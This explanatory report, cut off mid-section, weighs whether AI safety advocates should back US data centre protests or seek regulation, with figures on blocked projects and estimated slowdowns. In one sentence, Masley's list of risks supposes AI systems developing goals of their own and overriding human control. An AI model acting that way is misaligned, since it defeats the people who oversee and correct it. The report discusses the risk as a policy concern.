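# Whether AI safety advocates should oppose data centres or focus on regulation

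## What the disagreement is about and who takes which side

AI companies need data centres, which are buildings full of computers, to develop their systems and run them for customers. In the United States, residents now regularly organise against proposals for new ones. They may ask for support from a local AI safety group, which works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and the loss of human control. The group could join the campaign, hoping that fewer data centres will slow AI development. It could turn up mainly to meet people who already distrust the industry. It could politely decline and work instead on laws that bind AI developers wherever their computers are. Or it could stay out of the campaign because it thinks the campaign will damage the cause of AI safety.

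AI safety advocates who oppose data centres would be joining local campaigns like the one in Howell Township, a municipality of around 8,000 people in southern Michigan. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that on 23 September 2025 hundreds of residents came to a planning meeting that normally draws about three. They opposed a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar data centre, reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred of them spoke, almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. The township adopted a six-month moratorium in November, and the developer later withdrew. The same article puts attendance at the largest AI safety protest in US history, held in San Francisco in March 2026, at 200; earlier ones had drawn closer to 25. An alliance has obvious attractions for a movement of that size, even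 if many local opponents have other concerns, such as water.

### Why AI needs data centres

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve. Inference is the computation used when the finished model answers a question or carries out a task for a user. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, can occupy many thousands of chips for months. A single answer takes very little computation, but there are a great many users.

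Training and running frontier AI models takes computing power, or compute, on an industrial scale. The data centres that supply it draw as much power as small cities, according to Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence*, and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. Some safety advocates therefore care about data centres for a reason unconnected with the protests. To monitor or limit the most powerful AI, a government would have to know where these sites are. Rules that act on AI through its chips and data centres are called compute governance.

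Some data centres matter more to that purpose than others. Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* (2026) counts at least 4,000 in the United States, with some 3,000 more under construction or planned. Many are used for video streaming, online shopping or banking. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the campaign group Public Knowledge, writes that AI made up only about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025, though she expects the share to grow. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI and has spent a year and a half rebutting claims about data centres' water and energy use, estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses. He concludes that restrictions on new buildings mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users and don't affect the training runs.

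Masley's figure of a dozen is an impression rather than a count, and training and inference are less separate than he suggests. Many of the same chips can be used for both, and income from inference helps pay for the next training run. Still, a group that wants to slow frontier development has reason to ask what a proposed data centre is for before opposing it.

### What AI safety advocates want to prevent

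Masley lists four possible harms that are larger than a dry well or a higher electricity bill, but much less certain. People could use advanced AI maliciously, with effects he compares to those of access to nuclear weapons. Automated processes that nobody can follow could increasingly run society. A small group could use AI to concentrate power and lock in a permanent dictatorship. Or AI systems could develop goals of their own and override ours, perhaps fatally. He says that well-informed people disagree about whether each of these is nearly certain or impossible, and he treats finding out how likely they are as part of the work.

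These arguments often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a machine that can do most or all of what a human mind can do, and superintelligence, which means a machine that far exceeds the human mind. Some organisations see superintelligence as almost the whole problem, and this shapes their view of data centres. A group that wants to stop one kind of system from ever existing will look for a rule about that system, while a group that thinks AI in general is moving too fast may settle for anything that slows it down.

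Mass protest is also fairly new to this movement. People in AI safety have usually done technical research and tried to persuade officials and company staff, an approach that the journalist Alys Key, quoted in Understanding AI, calls "an inside game". They have been wary of street campaigning because they want to be taken seriously, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). The question of whether to stand with data centre opponents therefore adds to an older one about whether to campaign in public at all.

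### Chronology

The demand for a pause in AI and the resistance to data centres began separately. They met in late 2025.

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they would not, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter concerned training and did not ask anyone to stop building data centres.
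- 2024: Residents defeated several individual projects. In September the city council of Peculiar, Missouri, unanimously rejected one after neighbours objected to noise, light, energy use and the effect on property values.
- 2025: The opposition grew, and Howell Township adopted its moratorium in November. In Prince William County, Virginia, where developers proposed a 2,000-acre complex near the Manassas battlefield, the issue had already cost officials their posts in earlier years. Looking back in December, Fortune (2025) listed recalls, resignations and primary defeats there.
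- December 2025: More than 200 groups, led by the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national data centre moratorium, a temporary legal ban on building. They cited electricity bills and the climate. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was the first lawmaker to back them, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a newspaper report that his office republished.
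- 25 March 2026: Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction until Congress passes AI legislation.
- 11 June 2026: The coalition's demand returned with more than 520 signatories, as Food & Water Watch announced in *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).
- 14 July 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium, pausing certain environmental permits for data centres able to draw 50 megawatts or more.
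- 18 July 2026: Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) names the coordinator as HumansFirst, a group that a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement co-founded.
- September 2026: Sanders floated a ban on superintelligent AI itself, as reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, according to the news agency ANI.
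- 3 November 2026: The date of the US midterm elections, the first national elections since Sanders took up the moratorium. In July, Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) described democratic accountability over AI as a central issue of the campaign.

### Opposing construction because it slows AI

Sanders is the most prominent person to hold this view. "This process is moving very, very, quickly, and we need to slow it down," he said in a December video, which Wilkins reported in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Halt on Construction of New Data Centers*. His office's March announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes the bill as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity".

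How much of Sanders's case rests on AI safety is debatable. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement of 23 February welcoming a local moratorium in Denver, he began with land, water and electricity, moved on to the loss of tens of millions of jobs, and came last to the fear among some experts that AI could "escape human control". Purser takes that order as a sign that ordinary hostility to local construction is really driving the proposal, and points out that concerns about land and electricity lay behind Denver's decision. That seems too harsh on Sanders, though perhaps not on the wider movement. He says outright in the statement that environmental concerns are not the only reasons for a moratorium, and the text of the bill, in his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes both the 2023 pause letter and a later call to prohibit superintelligence.

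Others want the same halt for a different purpose. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls for a temporary national ban while legislators write rules on data centres to protect the public. Slower AI development would be a by-product. The institute argues that the ban should be national because developers who meet resistance in one district move to another with weaker rules, as happened when a project moved from Memphis across the state line.

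### Supporting the protests as a source of allies

On this view, the large number of people now arguing about AI matters far more than whether a given data centre is built. Someone who comes to a meeting about water may leave with a wider set of worries. A commenter on Purser's essay argues that because a bill like Sanders's addresses people's concerns about jobs and the environment, they may listen when it also raises the risks of AI to society. The commenter's model is the campaign for more housebuilding, which unites free-marketeers, developers, young renters and socialists, some of whom detest one another.

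HumansFirst makes a similar connection from the right. Its call for the July protests, reported in Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), named both the "unchecked and unwanted expansion" of data centres and "dangerous AI systems" as targets. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco protest of March 2026, is an example from inside AI safety. He and others there were pleased to have, in their words, "Bernie on our side", but his demand to the companies concerned a pause in developing models, not construction. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 participants to learn which of 11 arguments about AI's harms move people to act, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026).

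No large AI safety organisation appears to have made this its official policy, and early attempts at alliance have been awkward, as Understanding AI reports. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, went to a joint protest in Britain in February 2026 and complained afterwards of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". In a North Carolina congressional primary the following month, Sanders endorsed the challenger, Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. On the other side, Brian Merchant, who writes about labour and technology, said Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left", where many regard such talk as advertising for the industry.

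### Leaving data centres alone and seeking regulation

ControlAI, a campaign group that has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, has the most explicit policy of any AI safety organisation here. Writing for the group in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour say it supports neither a US ban on new data centres nor deregulation of AI. They want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with mutual inspection and penalties for countries that break it.

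Leahy and Alfour give two main reasons for rejecting the ban. First, companies unable to build in the United States could get around it by improving their algorithms, using the data centres they already have, or building abroad. As an illustration, they cite Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, who says that training the early language model GPT-2 may have cost around $43,000 and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Second, they argue that compute also serves military, scientific and economic ends, so a country that stopped building alone would weaken itself while trusting its rivals to follow. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have signed. The exception is superintelligence itself, which they think any country should ban, alone if necessary, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it.

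Purser reaches a similar conclusion, but her proposals are more domestic. She calls the moratorium "an attempted double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to pause AI's capabilities. She wants Congress to act on the technology directly, through controls on chip exports, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a public safety institute with power to require evaluations of frontier models. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a comparable case from the left, calling blocking data centres a "tempting shortcut" and democratic oversight the real challenge.

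Some activists put pressure on AI companies rather than on data centres or legislators. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes a march on 11 July from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. The marchers asked the head of every major laboratory to publicly promise to pause frontier development if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan says he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

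### Regarding the protests as harmful to AI safety

Masley judges the backlash "neutral to somewhat negative" for AI safety, but says he is deeply unsure. He thinks most opponents are angry about data centres, not AI. He also thinks false claims about water lead people to see AI as a useless waste, when the case for safety depends on people seeing it as powerful. He worries that voters will come to see a construction ban as the tough position on AI companies and a frontier-model law as the soft one. A politician who backs a moratorium would then get credit for doing something about AI, and the next safety bill would look unnecessary.

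*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a March 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, focuses more on partisanship. It predicts that opponents of regulation will cite the Sanders bill as proof that AI safety is left-wing environmentalism in disguise, and warns that supporters of every later proposal on compute may have to rebut that charge.

Neither writer rules out a good result. Masley says a national moratorium combined with strict export controls might be sound policy. The LessWrong post's ideal outcome is a bill that makes a pause respectable to discuss and then fails to pass. People who value the protests for the allies they bring hope for something similar. These two camps disagree mostly about what the public will remember afterwards.

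Many opponents of a moratorium belong to neither camp because they do not accept the premise that AI poses an existential risk. Omaar (2026), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, counts existential risk among the bill's "well-worn anxieties" in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*. Such critics may agree with ControlAI on how to vote on the bill but disagree with it on most other questions.

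### Organisations without a stated position

Several of the best-known groups appear to have taken no public position on the data centre protests. Their demands concern AI development itself:

| Organisation | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
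| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AGI, which it pursues through non-violent civil disobedience |
| PauseAI | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, and an international safety agency |

The Future of Life Institute makes its demand in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. MIRI's demand comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team. Stop AI explains its aims in a Q&A, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI has come closest to the wider backlash by co-organising the British protest that disappointed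 Hazelden. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leadership, appears to have taken no position on data centres either. If residents call a local chapter of any of these groups, the chapter will probably have to decide its own position.

### Two theories of change

Opposition to data centres rests on a theory of change, the chain of causes through which campaigners expect to reach their goal. People cannot stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model, as The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* observes, but they can object to a building at a council meeting. If enough people object, the theory goes, companies will get less compute or get it later. That would slow frontier development and give researchers and legislators more time. In another version of the theory, companies want to build so badly that they accept safety laws in exchange for permission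 to build.

Supporters of regulation focus on developers. Advocates would persuade legislators and the public that certain systems are dangerous. Legislators would then pass laws requiring testing, security or a halt, and an authority with the necessary expertise would enforce them. Developers would change what they build, whichever data centre they use. Those who favour a treaty want to extend this process to other countries.

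The case for each approach rests on several claims, mostly factual, and is only as strong as the weakest of them. Protests work only if they prevent construction rather than move it to another county or country, and if the lost compute is enough to hold back training even as algorithms improve. Someone must also have a use for the time gained. Regulation works only if legislators pass strong enough laws despite opposition from a well-funded industry, and enforce them before the AI systems that worry advocates arrive. An advocate who doubts that protests slow anything may still want to join them if they win support for such laws, but should stay away if they reduce that support. Much also depends on whether companies find protests or regulation harder to ignore.

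## How much data centre construction the opposition stops or moves

Nobody can observe what developers would have built without the protests, so the effect on construction can't be measured directly. Researchers instead count announced projects that stopped or slowed after meeting opposition, and add up the money developers said they would invest. The totals are large, but they measure disruption to plans rather than the amount of construction prevented. A project can stay in the count even after officials approve it or its developer finds another site a few miles away.

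### The counts and their definitions

The best-known total comes from *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Between May 2024 and March 2025, its researchers went through local news, government filings, petitions and social media in 28 states. They listed 16 projects, a few of which had met opposition as early as 2022 or 2023. Blocked projects made up $18 billion of the total and delayed ones $46 billion.

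Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked when local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. It counts a project as delayed when opposition has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. If the developer instead proposes something similar nearby, that counts as a new project and the old one stays blocked.

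Data Center Watch has continued the series. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for 2025. More than half of that total may have come from April to June, for which Fortune (2026) reported $98 billion. The next two figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

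Two rival counts cover the third quarter of 2026, both limited to projects that stopped altogether. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's count of 16 such projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) gives the second count, which draws on the outlet's own survey of officials, regulatory filings and local media.

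| Period | Counted by | Status of projects | Number | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
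| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Heatmap News | Cancelled | | About $130 billion |

One of the two third-quarter figures is twice the other, and a single project could account for the gap. Data Center Watch valued the Digital Gateway, a complex proposed beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, at $24.7 billion. Other accounts put it at $100 billion, which is more than Relae's total for the whole quarter. The rows also can't be added together, because a project that opponents delay in one period may be counted again if it is cancelled in a later one.

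Heatmap News considers its own figures too low because only about 60% of projects disclose a value. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) adds that the count leaves out some projects stalled by state-level pauses in Texas and New York. None of the trackers can count projects that developers never proposed because a town had already ruled them out. According to Tom's Hardware, communities now seek moratoria before anyone applies for a permit.

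### Why the totals overstate the loss

Some delays are short. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission refused a data centre in March 2024, the developer appealed, and the city council approved it five months later, in August. Data Center Watch lists the project as delayed. Officials had also approved delayed projects in Fort Worth, Texas, and in Powhatan County, Virginia, before the first count closed. Other projects lost more time. One in Fairfax County, Virginia, was deferred indefinitely in November 2022 and did not receive initial approval until September 2024, and a court ordered a halt of at least a year to Amazon's campus in Warrenton.

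A delayed project may still be cancelled. The Digital Gateway made up more than half of the delayed value in the first count, and opponents challenged its rezoning in court after it had been approved. S&P Global (2026) reports that the developer QTS abandoned the project in July 2026 after years of protests and lawsuits. Cancellation has also become more common. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February 2026, and that most affected projects were delayed rather than cancelled. By October, Heatmap News estimated that about half of the projects that had met local opposition that year had been cancelled.

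Developers usually face other obstacles besides opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports Sightline's forecast that 30% to 50% of the projects due to open in 2026 would be delayed or never open. It lists limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment as obstacles alongside community resistance. Data Center Watch itself warns against attributing delays to opposition alone. A developer that can't get electricity or a tenant may withdraw and blame local opposition.

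Many announced projects were also unlikely to go ahead soon, even without local opposition. The data firm Cleanview examines satellite images of data centre campuses every month and records when foundations and steel go up. Its *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026) reports that developers started building 38 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in the latest twelve months. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 10 GW. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, puts 158.6 GW of planned capacity in nine states and calls it 41% of the national pipeline, which implies a total near 387 GW. At the current pace, developers would need about a decade to start all of it. Opponents who defeat one of these proposals may therefore be stopping a project that would not have been built soon anyway.

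Dollar values also mislead when people compare them with the industry's annual spending, because they cover a project's whole construction, and developers build large campuses in phases over several years. Data Center Watch listed $130 billion of projects for the first quarter. That equals 18% of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026, as of their first-quarter results. If construction took an average of five years, a figure used here only for illustration, the projects would have cost $26 billion a year, or 3.6% of the four companies' spending. The comparison is loose whatever the construction time, because the four companies also spend outside the United States and other firms are behind many of the contested projects.

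A fairer comparison is between the lifetime cost of the defeated projects and that of the projects that went ahead. Cleanview estimates that the data centres developers started building in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Using Heatmap's figure of $260 billion for defeated projects, opponents defeated about $1 of proposed investment for every $4 that went ahead. That is a substantial share, even if some of the defeated projects would have failed anyway. It also helps explain how cancellations and construction could both reach records in the same year.

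Another circulating figure, 38 GW of stalled capacity, deserves little weight. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026) attributes it to Bernstein Research and describes it as two and a half times the capacity now operating in the United States. The figure appears to be 11% of a worldwide pipeline of 338 GW, but the article presents it as North American. The comparison puts operating capacity at 15 GW, whereas Cleanview now counts 65 GW. According to the article, the 38 GW also includes projects that simply moved.

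### What the state and local bans do

Most of the data centre construction lost so far has been lost through decisions about single projects, but a moratorium applies to every project in the area it covers, including those that nobody has organised against.

The clearest example is New York's order of 14 July 2026, which pauses permits for data centres of 50 megawatts (0.05 GW) or more for up to a year while officials study the effects of such sites in general. According to Live in the Future, very large electricity users, including data centres, were waiting in May for more than 12 GW of connections to the state's grid. The order delays some of that demand but does not cover smaller data centres.

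Maine nearly acted first. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped construction of large data centres until November 2027 and set up a council to evaluate new proposals (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, 2026). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in a dispute over an exception for one $550 million project. By July, legislators in 14 states other than New York had considered bills to ban or delay construction, and six of those bills had already failed, according to S&P Global.

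Towns and counties can act faster, and some of their bans have no end date. Peculiar, Missouri, blocked a proposed data centre in 2024 by removing data centres from its zoning ordinance. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, approved what Live in the Future calls the first permanent city ban by ballot. These bans are strong but cover very small areas. Temporary pauses such as Howell Township's six-month moratorium are more typical, although in that case the developer gave up.

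Texas matters far more to the national total, because Thomas puts 88.4 GW of planned capacity there, more than a fifth of the American pipeline. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, began a pause on new grid approvals and state permits for data centres, and widened it in September. Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had suggested a moratorium on all new data centres until the state could pass laws to protect residents. Republicans kept the state Senate, so the two parties will have to agree on what replaces the pause.

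Other winners made similar promises. Amy Acton in Ohio backs a moratorium until data centres meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs, and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia wants "a pause on all new construction". Thomas counts nine states with a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) gives a higher number, based on candidates' documented positions. It finds that more than a third of the 34 governors elected support bans or moratoria, including half of the Democrats.

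These are pledges, and politicians may weaken some of them once in office. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him by taking a tougher line on data centres. In an interview after he won, reported in KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, he discussed measures including disclosure of water and energy use, a requirement for community support and protecting people from higher bills. Rules like those would make data centres more expensive and perhaps slower to build, but would still allow them.

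### What developers are still building

A moratorium on new approvals has little effect on sites that are already approved. Thomas makes this point about the 56.7 GW that was under construction at the time of the election. In Texas, for example, the developer Crusoe started work on a 450-megawatt building for Microsoft at its Abilene campus in October, two months into Abbott's pause.

Cleanview's images show that construction starts fell during the summer. Developers started a record 11.7 GW of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.4 GW in the third. The number of buildings started fell from 96 to 65, while their average size stayed about the same. The fall coincided with the wave of cancellations, but it is weak evidence that protesters slowed construction. Capacity started in the third quarter was still 55% above the same quarter of 2025, and October's 4.6 GW was the second-highest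 monthly total on record.

Opposition also takes time to affect construction, because opponents usually defeat a project before its developer has permission to build. A cancellation in August removes a construction start that might have come months or years later. Cleanview says a data centre that opens today reflects a decision made two years ago. If the backlash of 2026 reduces capacity, the reduction should appear in construction starts during 2027 and in operating data centres around 2028. Monthly construction starts in Texas, Ohio and Georgia will be better evidence of whether the protests are working than the next total of blocked investment.

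### Whether blocked projects move

About four-fifths of the blocked value in the first Data Center Watch report comes from two projects whose developers returned with new proposals within months. The largest by far was a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, which the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024. In August Tract announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. A smaller developer, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million project in Henrico County, Virginia, and returned three months later with a plan for the same site. The new building would have a third of the floor area and stand on land that needed no rezoning. In both cases opponents won a better location or a smaller building, and in Arizona the region may have lost no computing capacity.

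Moving a data centre proposal to another town doesn't always get it built. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a $1.3 billion proposal from Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024. Residents of Burns Harbor, also in Indiana, fought another Provident proposal through the summer until the company withdrew it, promising a revision. Provident had not submitted a new version by March 2025.

The project that moved from Memphis across the state line, which the AI Now Institute cites in its case for a national ban, shows that a state border is not much of an obstacle either. People also cite Singapore, which restricted new data centres from 2019 to 2022 while developers turned to Johor in Malaysia. That is suggestive, but relocation is unusually easy from a crowded city-state with cheaper land next door. There is broader evidence from Europe, where customers used to lease mainly in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam,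 Paris and Dublin. In the first nine months of 2026 those cities took 23% of European leasing and the Nordic countries took 49%, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). The shift shows that customers will accept a different country, whether or not local opposition caused it.

Masley expects most state-level opposition in the United States to have the same result. He argues that training sites need little more than power and empty land, that America has plenty of both, and that counties usually compete for a data centre that another has rejected. His impression is that the big AI companies rarely fight opposition and just go elsewhere.

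Developers could avoid opposition by moving to another county more easily in 2024 than at the end of 2026. Data Center Watch now estimates that there are 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii, so a developer who leaves one county has a fair chance of meeting organised residents in the next. If Texas, Ohio and Georgia all pause construction at once, developers will also lose three of the obvious alternatives. No published study has followed a large sample of blocked projects to see where their capacity ended up. Judging from the available cases, a single refusal probably delays construction by months and costs the industry some money, but most of the capacity is built elsewhere.

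### Whether a lost site costs time

Opposition could cause a real loss because data centres are extremely scarce. In the main North American markets, only 1.4% of capacity was vacant in the first half of 2026, and tenants had already leased 80.4% of the capacity under construction, according to a survey by the property firm CBRE reported in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). A company that loses a planned site therefore can't easily rent a substitute. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that specialist AI cloud firms in the Asia-Pacific region pay extra for faster delivery, which shows that delays matter to them.

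When a developer gives up a site, power is the hardest thing to replace. Most large data centres need a grid connection, and the developer may have to wait for a new one. High-voltage transformers take 80 to 100 weeks to arrive, about twice as long as before 2022, according to Live in the Future. Many developers therefore plan their own gas plants. But Thomas points out that a gas plant needs an air permit, often from an office the governor controls, so a hostile governor can obstruct those plans too.

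Yet scarcity can also weaken the effect of a protest. If the industry is short of transformers and turbines, the equipment for a defeated project goes to another buyer, and the country ends up with about as much computing capacity as it would have had anyway. A defeated project reduces the total only if the industry is short of sites that have both power and permission. Leasing figures suggest it still finds plenty. Customers in North America leased a record 13.5 GW in the third quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which Heatmap recorded $130 billion of cancellations. Three of the four busiest markets were in Texas. Pauses across several large states would restrict the supply of sites more than hundreds of separate refusals have, because developers would all be competing for fewer alternatives at once.

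### Which sites train frontier models

AI safety advocates are particularly interested in the data centres used to train frontier models. As far as Masley knows, no block has affected any of the dozen or so campuses where he thinks this training happens.

The cases here are consistent with that. The projects that opponents have stopped were proposals, often for a customer the developer hadn't named. Campuses for well-known AI companies have kept growing. Besides the Abilene building, October's construction starts included 720 megawatts for Anthropic in West Virginia and 461 megawatts for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan. The three buildings made up more than a third of the capacity started that month. Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus 2, the data centre that Elon Musk's AI company built near Memphis, drew severe criticism for getting its power from 59 gas turbines without permits. It was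 still operating in September.

His figure of a dozen is harder to check because companies seldom disclose which buildings they use for training. The campuses named above are consistent with that figure, but the evidence would also fit a number half or twice as large. Cleanview's list of construction starts can show who will occupy a building, but not what they will run in it.

Masley's observation also concerns the sites in use today, while the campuses that will train frontier models in 2029 are mostly still proposals. Opponents may already have stopped one without anybody knowing. The $12 billion project that stalled in Culpeper County, Virginia, was reportedly for a company on the scale of Google or Meta, and the Digital Gateway would have covered 2,100 acres. Either could have been used for training or only for ordinary cloud services. But large companies have other options. Meta, the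 reported customer for the site that Howell Township turned away, has signed an agreement for 7 GW of power at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

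## How far less computing power would slow AI development

If a campaign prevents some data centre capacity from being built anywhere, estimates of how much this would slow AI range from a few hours to nine years, depending on the ban. The low estimate is for one state that stops building for a year. The high estimate is for a halt, from the start of 2027, to all growth in the compute that developers use for training and research. State pauses so far have been much closer to the low case.

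### A one-year ban in one state

The low estimate comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University. According to Masley, Narayanan thinks a one-year state ban on data centres would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked capacity elsewhere. Masley thinks they would build some of it elsewhere, so he expects an even shorter delay. He does not explain how Narayanan reached the figure, and Narayanan does not appear to have published the calculation.

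Suppose that AI compute triples every year and that a state due to host 2% of the year's new capacity bans new data centres. Compute starts the year at 1 unit and would normally end it at 3, so developers add 2 units. The ban removes 2% of those 2 units, or 0.04, and compute ends the year at 2.96, which is 1.3% lower. Dividing the natural logarithm of 3/2.96 by the natural logarithm of 3 gives a rough delay of 0.0122 years, or about 107 hours. If developers build 90% of the blocked capacity in other states, the delay falls to about 11 hours.

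By the same method, Narayanan's 5 to 10 hours would correspond to a state with 0.1% to 0.2% of the new capacity. He may have had a small state in mind, or he may have started from a larger share and lowered his estimate because AI progress depends on more than compute. An average state would have 2% of American capacity, but most states have less because a few have so much.

A pause that covers a larger area causes a longer delay. By Thomas's figures, Texas has a little over 20% of the national data centre pipeline, and the nine states where a pause has been imposed or promised have 41%.

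| Share of the year's new compute that a one-year ban covers | Delay in compute if nothing moves | Delay in compute if 90% moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 days | 11 hours |
| 20% | 48 days | 4.5 days |
| 41% | 106 days | 9 days |

These figures overstate the protesters' effect. They assume that a state's share of planned projects equals its share of what developers would have finished that year, but many planned projects will never open. They also leave out computing capacity outside the United States.

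New York's order, which runs to July 2027, is the closest real case to the illustration. If data centres accounted for all of the roughly 12 GW waiting for grid connections there, that would equal about 3% of the national pipeline, and losing it for a year would set back growth in compute by about a week. New York also has no plans to leave the industry. Sataua (2026), in *‘New York will lead the way’*, reports that Governor Hochul's moratorium includes a new model for funding AI infrastructure.

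Whether the delay lasts depends on what developers do when a ban ends. The illustration assumes that their computing power then grows at the old rate from a slightly lower level. If they instead build the postponed projects as well as the ones they had planned for later, computing power returns to its old path and the delay disappears.

### Why AI loses less time than compute does

Delaying compute by a week would not delay improvements in the best AI systems by a full week, because developers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. More compute does help, though. *AI 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, observes that once models start to make real progress on a task as developers scale them up, further scaling tends to bring predictable improvement.

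Forecasters often combine computing power and algorithmic progress in a single quantity, effective compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, estimated future algorithmic progress and converted it into an equivalent increase in training compute. If algorithms and hardware contribute equally and compute triples in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Developers then make up the 1.3% shortfall in about 54 hours instead of 107.

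A company that is short of compute can also serve fewer free users or drop its less promising experiments, and leave its main training run alone. Masley considers that a bad trade for safety, because the public would have less first-hand experience of what the improving models can do. His worry is reasonable in the short run but less convincing over several years, since income from customers helps pay for training.

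Delaying one data centre could sometimes slow AI development more than the change in national computing power suggests. A developer may plan to train its next model at one very large campus. If opponents delay that campus by six months, the developer may not be able to use small sites scattered around the country instead, and the model could be months late even though total computing power has barely changed.

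### A halt to all growth in compute

The high estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. The model forecasts events such as the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can replace human programmers in AI research.

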